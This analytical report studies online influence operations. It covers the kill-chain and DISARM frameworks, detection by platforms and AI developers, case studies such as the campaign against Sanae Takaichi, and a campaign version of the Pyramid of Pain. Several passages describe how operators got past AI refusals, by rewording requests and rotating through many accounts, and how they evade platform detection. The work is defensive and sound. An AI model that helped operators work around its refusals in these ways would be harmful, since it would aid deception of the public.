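| Coordinating and planning | Encrypted email and messaging; a fake publishing partnership with other websites |
| Testing platform defences | Not listed |
| Evading detection | Unwitting native-language authors; an unwitting American to run political Facebook advertisements; moving conversations to email |
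| Indiscriminate engagement | "No evidence (engagement was primarily targeted)" |
| Targeted engagement | Job advertisements and direct messages to writers; payment through PayPal; links posted in politically sympathetic Facebook groups |
| Compromising assets | "No evidence" |
| Enabling longevity | Giving unwitting people administrative rights; denying the exposure publicly and to contributors |

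An empty row can mean that the operators skipped a phase or that nobody could see it. Nimmo and Hutchins worked mainly from Facebook's and Twitter's takedown announcements, a Graphika report, and several freelancers' accounts to journalists. The freelancers knew how the operation had approached and paid them, which probably explains why targeted engagement has the longest entry. They would not have known whether anyone in Saint Petersburg had been testing what Facebook would remove.

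For comparison, Nimmo and Hutchins analysed the Russian military intelligence operation that hacked and leaked Clinton campaign emails in 2016. Their table for this operation has entries in all ten phases, but the US Department of Justice had published details that normally stay private, including leased servers, payments, messages and the hackers' tests of whether their malware could connect to its target. The two tables alone therefore don't establish that military intelligence used more phases than the troll farm.

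Filling in the tables also takes judgement. For PeaceData, recruiting unwitting native-language authors counts as evading detection, but recruiting contributors in the target countries counts as targeted engagement. A third table covers V_V, the anti-vaccine movement whose members wrote "vaxcin" and booked large numbers of genuine vaccination appointments, then cancelled them at the last minute. Nimmo and Hutchins classify the cancelled bookings as compromising assets, though V_V had not taken over anybody's account or information. Another analyst might have put them elsewhere or decided they did not fit.

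### How DISARM records an incident

DISARM succeeded AMITT and is much more detailed than the ten-phase chain. The DISARM Foundation's *A brief history of DISARM* traces the idea to a workshop on hybrid warfare in the summer of 2018. AMITT's developers later merged it with SP!CE, though MITRE keeps a separate version of SP!CE with the scoring. The Foundation has maintained the combined catalogue since late 2021, and anyone can use it for free. The European Union's diplomatic service has adopted it, and in 2023 the EU and the United States made it part of a common standard for sharing information about foreign campaigns.

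The catalogue has four phases, which contain 16 tactics. Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, list them as follows:

| Phase | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Plan | Plan strategy; plan objectives; target audience analysis |
| Prepare | Develop narratives; develop content; establish social assets; establish legitimacy; microtarget; select channels and affordances |
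| Execute | Conduct pump priming (a small release before the main one); deliver content; maximise exposure; drive online harms; drive offline activity; persist in the information environment |
| Assess | Assess effectiveness |

Each tactic contains techniques, and each technique has a code. Version 1.6.1 has 391 techniques, 288 of which are more specific versions of others, according to *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, a guide by the Lithuanian research group Debunk.org. For example, T0085 is developing text-based content, and T0085.001 is developing AI-generated text. All of these techniques belong to the "Red" framework, which describes what operators do. A separate "Blue" framework lists 140 countermeasures from a 2019 workshop. The DISARM Foundation advises caution with these because they include measures such as censorship.

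Newman (2022), in *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards*, worked through an incident from the Ghostwriter operation. On 12 January 2021, the hijacked Twitter account of Iwona Michałek, a Polish deputy minister, announced that she no longer wanted to belong to the governing party, calling it the party of "murderers, thieves, and executioners". A cartoon showed the party's leader in prison. Newman first recorded what had appeared and when. He then asked which actors, behaviour and content were involved, and matched the answers to DISARM's codes: T0011 for hijacking a legitimate account, T0021 for memes, T0038 for Twitter, and a further code for content creation. He could then look up countermeasures linked to each technique and export the record in a standard format for others to use.

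The record describes how the hijackers spread the message but does not identify them. Under "actors", Newman listed only Michałek, whose account they had taken over. Debunk.org recommends assessing responsibility separately, since unrelated operations can use the same techniques. It also advises analysts to keep a link or screenshot beside each code so that others can check it.

An analyst can use codes to compare cases that look quite different. Debunk.org investigated a network of X accounts with names like @SprinterFamily, which spread pro-Kremlin narratives and changed their names to appear new. It also investigated a fake journalist who lured candidates in Lithuania's 2024 presidential election into online interviews. A Belarusian YouTube channel then published manipulated versions of the interviews. Both reports list the techniques "distort facts" and "geographic segmentation". They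 also list "create inauthentic accounts", which no longer exists in version 1.6.1, so anyone comparing old and new records has to check which version each one uses.

DISARM has its own pyramid, which is easy to mistake for the Pyramid of Pain. Its levels show how the parts of a campaign fit together, not how hard they are to replace. At the top are *campaigns*, which have long-term objectives, followed by *incidents*, which are shorter bursts of activity, *narratives*, which are the stories an operator tells, and *artefacts*, such as messages, images and accounts. In Newman's example, Ghostwriter is the campaign and the hijacking is an incident. The deputy minister's supposed break with her party is the narrative, and the tweet and the cartoon are artefacts. Operators plan from the top down, while defenders usually find artefacts first and work upwards.

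### Eighty coded incidents

The largest study discussed here that looks for patterns in DISARM codes, by Pastor-Galindo and colleagues, covers 80 incidents. It builds on work at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, where researchers had read reports on 81 foreign campaigns against elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024 and tagged each campaign with DISARM techniques. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues picked seven techniques for acting on social networks, such as posting content, commenting, buying advertisements and harassment. They linked each technique to the preparation it needs and called each combination a strategy. They matched 80 of the 81 campaigns to at least one strategy.

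| Strategy | Share of the 80 cases |
|---|---|
| Narrative release (posting content) | 97.5% |
| Narrative manipulation (using advertisements to lead people to distorted material) | 66.2% |
| Information pollution (flooding a discussion) | 63.7% |
| Narrative support (making a story look popular) | 48.8% |
| Narrative amplification (getting people to share it) | 42.5% |
| Counter-narrative reaction (commenting and replying) | 32.5% |
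| Target degradation (harassment) | 30.0% |

In 74 of the cases the operators used more than one strategy, most often four. They used only about 30 of the 120 possible combinations. Investigators might therefore expect certain strategies to occur together, and could look for the others when they find one.

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues take the match with 80 cases as a sign that their method captures the critical techniques, but this is weak evidence. Posting content is one of the seven techniques, and nearly every online campaign does it. The percentages also describe only campaigns that had already been exposed and documented, so they leave out methods that nobody has noticed. Most importantly for detection, the study has no honest campaigns for comparison. Political parties also post content, buy advertisements and reply to critics, so they might score highly on several strategies.

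### Whether two coders would agree

Counting codes only makes sense if different analysts would assign roughly the same ones. Debunk.org warns that two analysts can file the same behaviour under different techniques. No published test seems to measure how often this happens with DISARM, or how often an AI system and an analyst assign the same techniques. Disagreement is likely because DISARM has so many techniques. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Objects* notes that one technique can belong to several tactics because it can serve several goals, so an analyst sometimes has to judge what an operator was trying to achieve.

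In a 2022 report described as a test of DISARM, Newman defined two imaginary users, a communications practitioner new to DISARM and an experienced analyst. He checked the catalogue and its software against standard criteria for usability and credibility. DISARM met all the criteria he considered applicable, and he concluded that a beginner would find it intuitive. He did not measure agreement between users, and his conclusion would be more convincing if several beginners had coded the same incident separately.

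Results from similar tasks suggest what such a test might show. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between people who followed written guidelines to mark hacking techniques in threat reports, sentence by sentence. Influence operations may be harder to label consistently. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), agreement between people judging whether groups of texts formed a disinformation narrative was only 0.50 to 0.58.

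In the same study, the language models' majority view agreed with the people's majority view about as well as the people agreed among themselves, at 0.53 to 0.64. But the two sets of models agreed with each other more closely, at 0.76 to 0.83, and tended to flag disinformation where people did not. If DISARM coding works similarly, two AI systems could assign the same codes and both be wrong. Both experiments tested other tasks, though, so neither gives a figure for DISARM.

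### From describing a campaign to detecting one

Nimmo and Hutchins acknowledge in a note that their chain relies on analysis after the fact. Its immediate use is to describe and compare operations already found. It can help detect new ones indirectly, when investigators notice a method in old cases and build a way to detect it. AI-generated profile pictures are an example. Researchers first saw a campaign use them on a large scale in 2019, and by April 2022 all four networks in Meta's latest report on coordinated inauthentic behaviour had them.

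In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Toledano and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this kind of search. Their AI agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, first summarised a set of social media data. It then chose a DISARM technique, worked out what traces the technique should leave, and wrote database queries to look for them. If it chose "flooding the information space", for example, it might check whether some hours had unusually many comments. The agent did this 14 times for each of two datasets and made at most three claims each time.

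One dataset came from a Chinese campaign on X against the businessman and dissident Guo Wengui. It contained 617 accounts that X had linked to the campaign and 157 ordinary accounts that discussed the same subject. The other contained 595,814 comments that 30,297 accounts had posted in Moldovan Telegram channels around the 2025 election. Researchers at the company OpenMinds had verified 584 of these accounts as bots. A claim passed if accounts that fitted the pattern had at least three times higher odds of being labelled than the rest, and the difference was statistically significant.

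Of the 84 claims, 24 passed. At least one claim passed in nine of the 14 rounds on Telegram and five of the 14 on X. The agent's most useful discovery on X was a burst of new accounts in August 2018, 97% of which belonged to the campaign. That is only modestly higher than the share across the whole dataset, which was about 80%. Telegram was a better test because bots were under 2% of the accounts. There, the agent's patterns led the researchers to more than 30 automated-looking accounts that the original investigation had missed. Using the model cost $11.40 in total.

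The experiment tested whether a pattern separates labelled accounts from others, but not whether the agent had assigned the right technique. Because the agent chose a technique before looking for a pattern, everything it found had a DISARM code by design, and it may have missed behaviour with no obvious code. It also missed some signs that human investigators had used. It did not detect pairs of accounts on X that repeatedly retweeted the same posts within minutes of each other, or repeated links on Telegram to the same AI-generated videos.

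In both datasets, people already knew there was a campaign. The X data consisted of posts about the campaign's target, and the 30 extra Telegram accounts enlarged an operation that OpenMinds had already found. Finding an unknown campaign would mean running such searches on ordinary political discussion, where there may be nothing to find and every pattern that honest users share produces false alarms. Tseng and colleagues saw a small example of this on Telegram. Duplicate comments are a well-known sign of coordination, but ordinary people also post the same short replies and emojis.

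## What a platform can detect and do at each stage

The AI agent that looked for DISARM techniques could search little more than posts, comments and account details. A platform also has records of which email address and internet connection people used to open an account, who else has logged in from the same place, and which accounts it has removed before. Email providers, domain registrars and AI developers hold other evidence. Nimmo and Hutchins conclude that no single investigative team "has a monopoly on insights into online operations".

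The matrix below sorts the ten phases into five groups. It puts evading detection with posting because operators do both throughout a campaign. Each entry is something a defender might notice, not proof of a campaign, and a dash means the defender usually sees nothing useful. The entries for email and domain providers are mostly inferences, because these companies seem to publish very little about influence campaigns.

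| Stage | Platform | Email or domain provider | AI developer | Outside researcher | Innocent explanation | Available action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up and disguising assets | Bursts of new accounts; shared connections, email providers or pictures | Batches of addresses or domains from one customer | Requests for invented biographies, logos or faces | Creation dates, name changes, copied photos | A news event; a marketing agency; a wish for privacy | Ask for verification; limit new accounts; refuse registration |
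| Research, planning and testing | Bulk searches; variations of a post that probe the rules | – | Plans, target lists, work reports | – | Journalism, market research, ordinary campaigning | AI developer refuses, bans and warns others; platform slows bulk collection |
| Posting and engagement | Timing, repeated text or links, advertising payments | – | Batches of comments in different voices | Public posts on several platforms, until someone removes them | Supporters sharing a slogan; paid marketing | Show posts to fewer people; reject advertisements; remove the network |
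| Takeover of others' assets | New devices; changed administrators | Unusual logins and password resets | Requests for phishing messages or tools | A sudden change of voice or subject | A new phone; new staff | Lock the account and return it to its owner |
| Survival after removal | Familiar connections, names and pictures | New domains that lead to old sites | The same instructions from a new account | A persona that reappears | A wrongly banned user; a fan or copycat | Block replacements; share indicators |

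Some of these actions match the verbs in the 2011 intrusion matrix. Refusing a registration denies the operator an account, removing a network disrupts the campaign, and showing its posts to fewer people degrades it. None of the actions in the last column deceives the operator. A platform could leave known accounts running to study them, but the public would keep reading their posts.

### Setting up and disguising assets

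Most of the evidence at this stage is in a platform's private records, but some is public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign supporting Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. On 14 and 15 October 2025, its operators registered a set of Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. One of them, El Horizonte, listed an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook's public information about the Page placed its administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The registration dates alone would prove little, since a publisher might launch several local editions in one week.

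Operators can avoid a suspicious creation date by acquiring an old account. A Page called Kenya Watchtower, which published material from a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia, had previously been called Farmtown5. OpenAI took the earlier name as a sign that the operators had acquired the Page from an unrelated supplier. The same user's articles often appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research repository or the university's library, and his photograph matched one of a law student in Saint Petersburg. Anyone can make these checks, but they take time for each persona.

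Domain records can connect sites that look independent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news sites run by LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites on shared infrastructure. A registrar might have noticed the batch, but advertising agencies have legitimate reasons to register dozens of domains, so the registrar would have had to look at what the sites published to tell the difference.

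### Research, planning and testing

Platforms can see someone searching for people or copying large numbers of profiles, but journalists and market researchers do this too. Platforms usually can't see the plan itself, only its results. An AI developer can see the plan if the operator asks for help writing it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how operators in the Chinese campaign against American data centres had ChatGPT edit a work report about building a following on Facebook and keeping their accounts from being removed. They planned backup accounts and wanted to keep the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

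The work report also proposed testing different topics, formats and audiences, as advertisers do. Testing what the platform will remove is more suspicious, and the platform is well placed to notice it because it sees both the posts and its decisions about them.

### Posting and engagement

This stage leaves the most evidence, but honest users' activity produces much of the same evidence. An operator in Kenya used Claude to produce political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous opinion. Anthropic found that the same person used the same method to promote retail brands. A platform comparing the two sets of posts might see little difference between them except the subject. Methods for finding coordinated accounts face this problem whenever agencies and supporters also post together.

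Nimmo and Hutchins expect operations to differ most in how they approach particular audiences, so this stage can help investigators recognise a known operator. It also leads to the hardest enforcement decisions. If the evidence is weak, a platform can stop recommending the posts while it investigates. This does less damage than deleting the account if the user turns out to be honest, though that user may never find out why their posts lost readers.

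Some campaigns reach their audiences through channels that social media platforms do not control. Anthropic found a Russian-run operation that supplied daily material to Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station in the Central African Republic. A platform could remove copies of the broadcasts from its own site, but it could not stop the station from airing them.

### Takeover of others' assets

The account's real owner can often tell the platform what happened, which makes this stage easier to judge than the others. A login from a new device could mean a stolen account or a new phone, and the owner knows which. The platform can lock the account, return it to the owner and remove whatever the intruder posted.

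This depends on the owner noticing. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts as an additional device, then turned off read receipts to avoid being noticed while it copied their conversations. An influence operator could use the same kind of access to send messages in the victim's name. Nimmo and Hutchins also mention outsiders who persuaded a Page's administrators to add them and then removed the original administrators. To the platform, the change of administrators would look voluntary at first.

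### Survival after removal

After removing a campaign, a platform can compare new accounts with the removed ones, because returning operators often reuse details such as a name, picture or connection. A user banned by mistake may also return with the same name and connection, so a match should also lead to a review of the original ban.

Operators can replace some assets quickly. Nimmo and Hutchins report that after Meta blocked the first web addresses used by Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European news sites, the operation created hundreds of new domains that redirected people to the fake sites. By October 2022, Meta had blocked and exposed more than 250 of them. Meta was blocking each domain only after it appeared, but a domain provider might have been able to stop several at once if it had known that they belonged together.

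Companies can also warn one another. OpenAI told Anthropic about users who had returned to its service after a ban, and this led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation.

### Combining weak signals

Some invented numbers show why a platform should look for combinations such as Nimmo and Hutchins's unusual email provider and AI-generated faces. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's million new accounts belong to such a campaign. Of these, 80% use the provider and 90% have a generated face, compared with 1% and 2% of ordinary accounts. If the two signs occur independently within each group, the results are:

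| Rule | Campaign accounts found | Ordinary accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts in the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Generated face | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Both | 720 | 200 | 78% |

The combined rule misses somewhat more of the campaign but flags far fewer innocent people. Still, 200 innocent people would lose their accounts if the platform banned everyone who matched, so it would be better to ask for verification first.

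The result depends heavily on the signs being independent. People who care about privacy might choose both an unusual email provider and a generated face. If a fifth of the provider's ordinary customers had generated faces, the combined rule would flag about 2,000 ordinary accounts, and only 26% of its matches would belong to the campaign.

The profile picture has become a weaker signal for similar reasons. Portraits from StyleGAN 2, the image generator in Nimmo and Hutchins's example, were fairly easy to recognise because the eyes were in almost the same place in every image. Newer generators can show an invented person from any angle and in any setting, and honest users also make profile pictures with AI. No published count of these users seems to exist, but if they made up a fifth of all ordinary accounts, the combined rule would again be right only 26% of the time. Operators have also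 had years to read about the signal, and can change a profile picture in seconds.

Generated faces can still add to other evidence. Many of the more than 250 X accounts that commented on the LKM sites' material had them. Most of these accounts were created in June and July 2025, around when the agency was registering its domains. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. A platform would have good reason to investigate this combination even if it could not tell which faces were real.

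### The operation against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's prime minister that month. According to OpenAI, the plan was to spread negative comments about her, pose as foreign residents in emails complaining about her position on immigration, and use fake accounts to stir up anger over living costs. Operators would also accuse her of far-right leanings, direct resentment at American tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

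ChatGPT refused, which in the matrix's terms denied the operator help at the planning stage. At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign. It had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models, using five of the six themes and leaving out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI learned from the report what to look for.

The report listed hashtags, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for that phrase and found small numbers of posts from late October on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. The accounts were created around the same time, including a YouTube channel with videos of Takaichi that dated from 27 October. A platform could have noticed these dates at the set-up stage, but a new prime minister also gives honest people a reason to open accounts and talk about politics. The hashtag was a better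 indicator because it was rare and awkward Japanese, so few people would have used it by chance.

In November, accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic version of the phrase. The YouTube channel had uploaded one video three times, first with an English title and then with each version of the hashtag, which suggested that the same operators had updated their wording. OpenAI also found an X account that had used the original hashtag on 19 November. In January, that account had posted nine replies attacking a human rights group and the dissident Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li. The account therefore linked the campaign to earlier harassment of Chinese dissidents. An investigator who saw only the January replies would have had no obvious reason to connect them with Japanese politics.

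There is no sign that the Takaichi campaign took over anyone's account, so that row stays empty. On survival, the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI could not check this, and it is unclear which signals the platforms used. An official writing to superiors has little reason to invent losses, though he might exaggerate the size of the operation. The operation continued after the removals, as the posts with the newer hashtag show.

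Few people saw the material that was still online. On 28 November, none of the channel's videos of Takaichi had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and posts on X typically had no engagement. OpenAI's sample was probably incomplete because platforms had already deleted some of the material. Early removal may have limited the campaign's reach, but posts that stayed up for weeks did no better, so the campaign might have failed anyway.

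The user called this work "cyber special operations" and said it was part of a much larger effort. The user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere and more than 100 tactics. One unit claimed to have made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and reported that fewer than 150 of the posts had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI matched some of the activity to public posts but could not verify the totals.

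Some tactics used platforms' own enforcement against dissidents. According to the user, operators provoked a dissident called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account by 29 November, and a search for him brought up impostors instead. The user also quoted an official as saying that operators had sent a platform forged American county court documents to get material removed. A platform that removes accounts automatically after enough complaints would help this kind of campaign. Removal therefore needs human review, even though review gives a real campaign more time to operate.

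### What AI developers add

An AI developer can connect posts that have nothing obvious in common. In one case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. X could see the accounts and their different texts, but only OpenAI could see that the texts came from the same prompt. One post had over 150,000 views and another had 57, probably because the first account had more than 600,000 followers and the second had 827.

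Anthropic argues that seeing a campaign at this stage often lets the company intervene before the campaign gets going. The nine influence cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 give some idea of how early that is.

| Operation | Main use of Claude | How Anthropic found it | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff contracts, forged documents | Outside tip | Four |
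| LKM's fake news sites | Writing and slanting articles | Own investigation | Two |
| Turkish company's election platform, aimed at Malaysia | Targeting voters and managing fake accounts | Internal detection | Two |
| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and scripts | Internal detection | No rating |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and personas | Own investigation | Three |
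| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | Automated batches of headlines and stories | Own investigation | Three |
| Network aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonating an activist, profiling people in Iran | Own investigation | Two |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of posts | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| UAE-directed campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Reports, dossiers and testimony | Own investigation | Three |

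Anthropic found seven of the nine operations itself. In every case, though, the operators already had material or accounts in public use. LKM's network had published at least 8,913 articles. Most of the operations had attracted little genuine attention, so Anthropic stopped these after they had started posting but before they had built much of an audience. The nine may be unrepresentative, since Anthropic chose notable cases, and a campaign stopped at the planning stage would leave less to describe.

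Prompts can also reveal intentions, which a platform normally has to infer. The operator in Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Users in Iran hid their locations with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but told Claude which institutions they worked for. Such statements are much harder to explain away than a burst of new accounts.

Refusals had a more limited effect. The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a document as material for political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording that served the same end. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so banning one would not have stopped the work. The developer can still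 learn from these attempts if it connects them.

A developer cannot see what operators do with another company's model, so each company may see only part of the work. The user who wrote about Africa with OpenAI's ChatGPT also worked with images from Google's Gemini. If operators run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer receives the prompts or can close the account. The reports on "cyber special operations" mentioned experiments with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm these reported experiments, and learned of them only because the user kept bringing the reports to ChatGPT for editing.

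Some Chinese operators have moved to private models, but those behind the two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used ChatGPT, and the company could not say why. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases can't show how many operators have switched, because both companies mostly see the ones who haven't. Platforms have their own evidence whichever kind of model an operator uses. X had apparently suspended a group of accounts connected to one of the June campaigns independently of OpenAI's investigation. The accounts all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

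### What outside researchers can get in 2026

Outsiders can still read public posts, compare photographs and look up creation dates, as OpenAI did in the Takaichi case, but collecting enough posts to search for patterns has become harder. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics to its research data feed in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers widely used to study its platforms, the following year. A British taskforce on the problem, with Boutopoulou as lead author, concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

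The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. A national regulator must first vet researchers who want data that is not public. The conditions for applicants include belonging to a research institution, studying risks covered by the Act and publishing their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025).

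Even public data can be hard to get. Democracy Reporting International (2025) complained that LinkedIn did not specify which data tool researchers would receive. The only public tool made for regulatory purposes gave users access to their own data, which doesn't help researchers study networks of other people's accounts. The European Commission has fined X and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress in cases over public data (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

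The vetted route could provide some of the private evidence in the matrix, but it started slowly. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. No researcher had yet obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), researchers describe requesting data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Their request was rejected on 19 February 2026 for problems with five of seven points, including their proof of independence from commercial interests.

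The YouTube channel attacking Takaichi was one day old when the researchers applied. By the time they got an answer, OpenAI had traced the campaign through November, and platforms had reportedly removed nearly 200 of its accounts months earlier. A procedure this slow may help researchers study old campaigns or check a platform's claims about them, but it can't help catch one in progress.

AI developers are only beginning to come under these rules. The EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act has no separate category for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Researchers may now be able to request data from OpenAI under the Act, but it is unclear whether the search engine listing would cover the conversations in which operators plan campaigns and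 draft posts.

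## The Pyramid of Pain applied to campaign indicators

An awkward Japanese hashtag led OpenAI to posts from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but within weeks the operators were using a reworded version. A defender gains more from an indicator that takes longer to replace. David Bianco, a network security analyst, based a ranking on this idea in a 2013 blog post, *The Pyramid of Pain*. The security company Mandiant had just published a report on a Chinese hacking group, and Bianco saw many defenders discussing its long list of domain names but few discussing another appendix, which described how more than 40 of the group's tools behaved. The group could have replaced its domains in a day or two, but rewriting its tools would have taken much longer.

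### Bianco's levels

Hutchins and colleagues had sorted indicators into atomic, computed and behavioural types. Bianco sorted them by how hard it is for an attacker to replace them once defenders know about them.

| Level, from the base up | Bianco's label | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | Trivial | Change one bit of the file |
| IP addresses | Easy | Switch to another address or use a proxy |
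| Domain names | Simple | Register and host a new name, then wait for it to work everywhere |
| Network and host artefacts | Annoying | Work out which trace gave the tool away, then reconfigure it |
| Tools | Challenging | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Tough | Learn new ways of working |

The pyramid's base is wide because defenders can collect far more indicators there. One piece of malware can have an almost unlimited number of hashes, but an attacker has only a few habits.

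Artefacts are traces that distinguish an attacker's activity from a legitimate user's. Bianco's example is a tool that identifies itself to websites with a string containing an extra space. If defenders block that string, the attacker can easily remove the space, but first has to find out why the tool stopped working. At the top of the pyramid, defenders detect a technique regardless of which tool the attacker uses. Bianco thought that an attacker who lost several techniques would have to give up or start from scratch.

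Bianco places fuzzy hashes near the tools level instead of at the base with ordinary hashes. An ordinary hash is the most accurate indicator on the pyramid because two different files almost never share one, but it changes completely if the attacker alters a single bit. Fuzzy hashes come out similar for similar files. Bianco puts them higher because an attacker has to change much more of a file to escape the match, and because analysts mostly use them to recognise variants of a known tool. An indicator's level therefore depends on how much an attacker must change to avoid it, whatever its technical form. By the same reasoning, a search for similar social media posts belongs higher on a pyramid for influence campaigns than a search for identical posts, which belongs at the base.

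In his essay for Splunk's *Bluenomicon*, Bianco traces the idea behind the Pyramid of Pain to his work in 2009 at a multinational company, where a state-sponsored group he calls APTX kept breaking in. His team began by looking for the addresses and domains of the group's servers, and missed a lot. It then noticed a pattern in the web addresses that APTX's software generated. When APTX encrypted its traffic, the team found a typo that recurred in its security certificates. When APTX changed protocols, the team recognised a "heartbeat" signal that kept connections open. APTX could not have changed the heartbeat without major work on its software.

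Finally, the team looked for one of APTX's habits. The group always collected stolen data in one place and packed it into encrypted RAR files (compressed archives) of exactly 650 million bytes each. A rule for encrypted RAR files caught a transfer, and the team blocked it. The team watched APTX try to work out what had gone wrong and then leave. The group tried to return several times and failed. This is a single case, told by the pyramid's inventor, and APTX may have moved on to easier targets.

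### A version for influence campaigns

The following proposed version of the pyramid ranks indicators as Bianco's does, by how hard they are to replace. The order of the upper levels is a judgement, because nobody seems to have measured this difficulty across a whole campaign.

| Bianco's level | Campaign indicators | Cost of replacement | Effect of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash values | Exact copies of a text or image | Almost nothing | A model can reword every copy |
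| IP addresses | IP addresses, phone numbers, email addresses | Often cents | Probably little |
| Domain names | Website domains | A small fee, plus material to fill the site | Filling a site has become cheap |
| Artefacts | Creation dates, former names, page histories, administrators' locations | Waiting, or buying an older account; more if it has an audience | Profiles are easy to invent, but platforms' records stay the same |
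| Tools | Posting software and AI models | Development and training | Models are easy to exchange |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Working methods | New routines, staff or partners | Some tasks become automatic, but routines can survive |

### Texts, phone numbers and domains

Operators often repeat a message on purpose. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, which share a single hand-written message many times to exploit people's tendency to believe claims they see repeatedly. A platform can find identical messages with a simple search, but an operator with a language model can reword the claim each time. *TeleTwin* (2026) likewise notes that language models have made it easy to avoid another signal, accounts pushing the same content into a trending topic at the same moment.

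Looking for AI writing instead doesn't solve the problem. According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), people recognise AI text with only 50 to 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and detection software is unreliable on short texts. Even a perfect detector would also flag honest posts written with AI.

Many platforms verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia for the year to July 2025. At the American price, an operator could verify 1,000 accounts for $260.

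When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with numbers bought from one large vendor and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers sold to businesses, but numbers from physical SIM cards look like those of ordinary customers. Platforms can therefore make this level somewhat more expensive, as can governments that require photo ID for SIM cards. But one country's ID rule has limited effect on Facebook, because an operator can register an account in one country and use it in another. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so operators on those apps need local numbers. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram.

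Domains are also cheap, and Bianco noted in 2013 that many providers had lax rules and charged nothing. Articles used to be the larger expense for a fake news site, but a model can now write them. Traces that several sites share are more useful to defenders than the domain names. Lawfare describes seven news sites in a numbered network linked to the Pentagon, including Al-Fassel News in Arabic (gc_1) and Pishtaz News in Farsi (gc_3). Entorno Diario, which was aimed at Latin America, went offline after just over two years, but its label, gc_4, still connects it to the others. An investigator who knows the series can also look for missing numbers.

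### Account histories and audiences

The operation that OpenAI called "No Bell" left evidence at two levels of the pyramid, and its operator tried to remove only the kind that is easier to change. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta. The ChatGPT user's articles on African politics often appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

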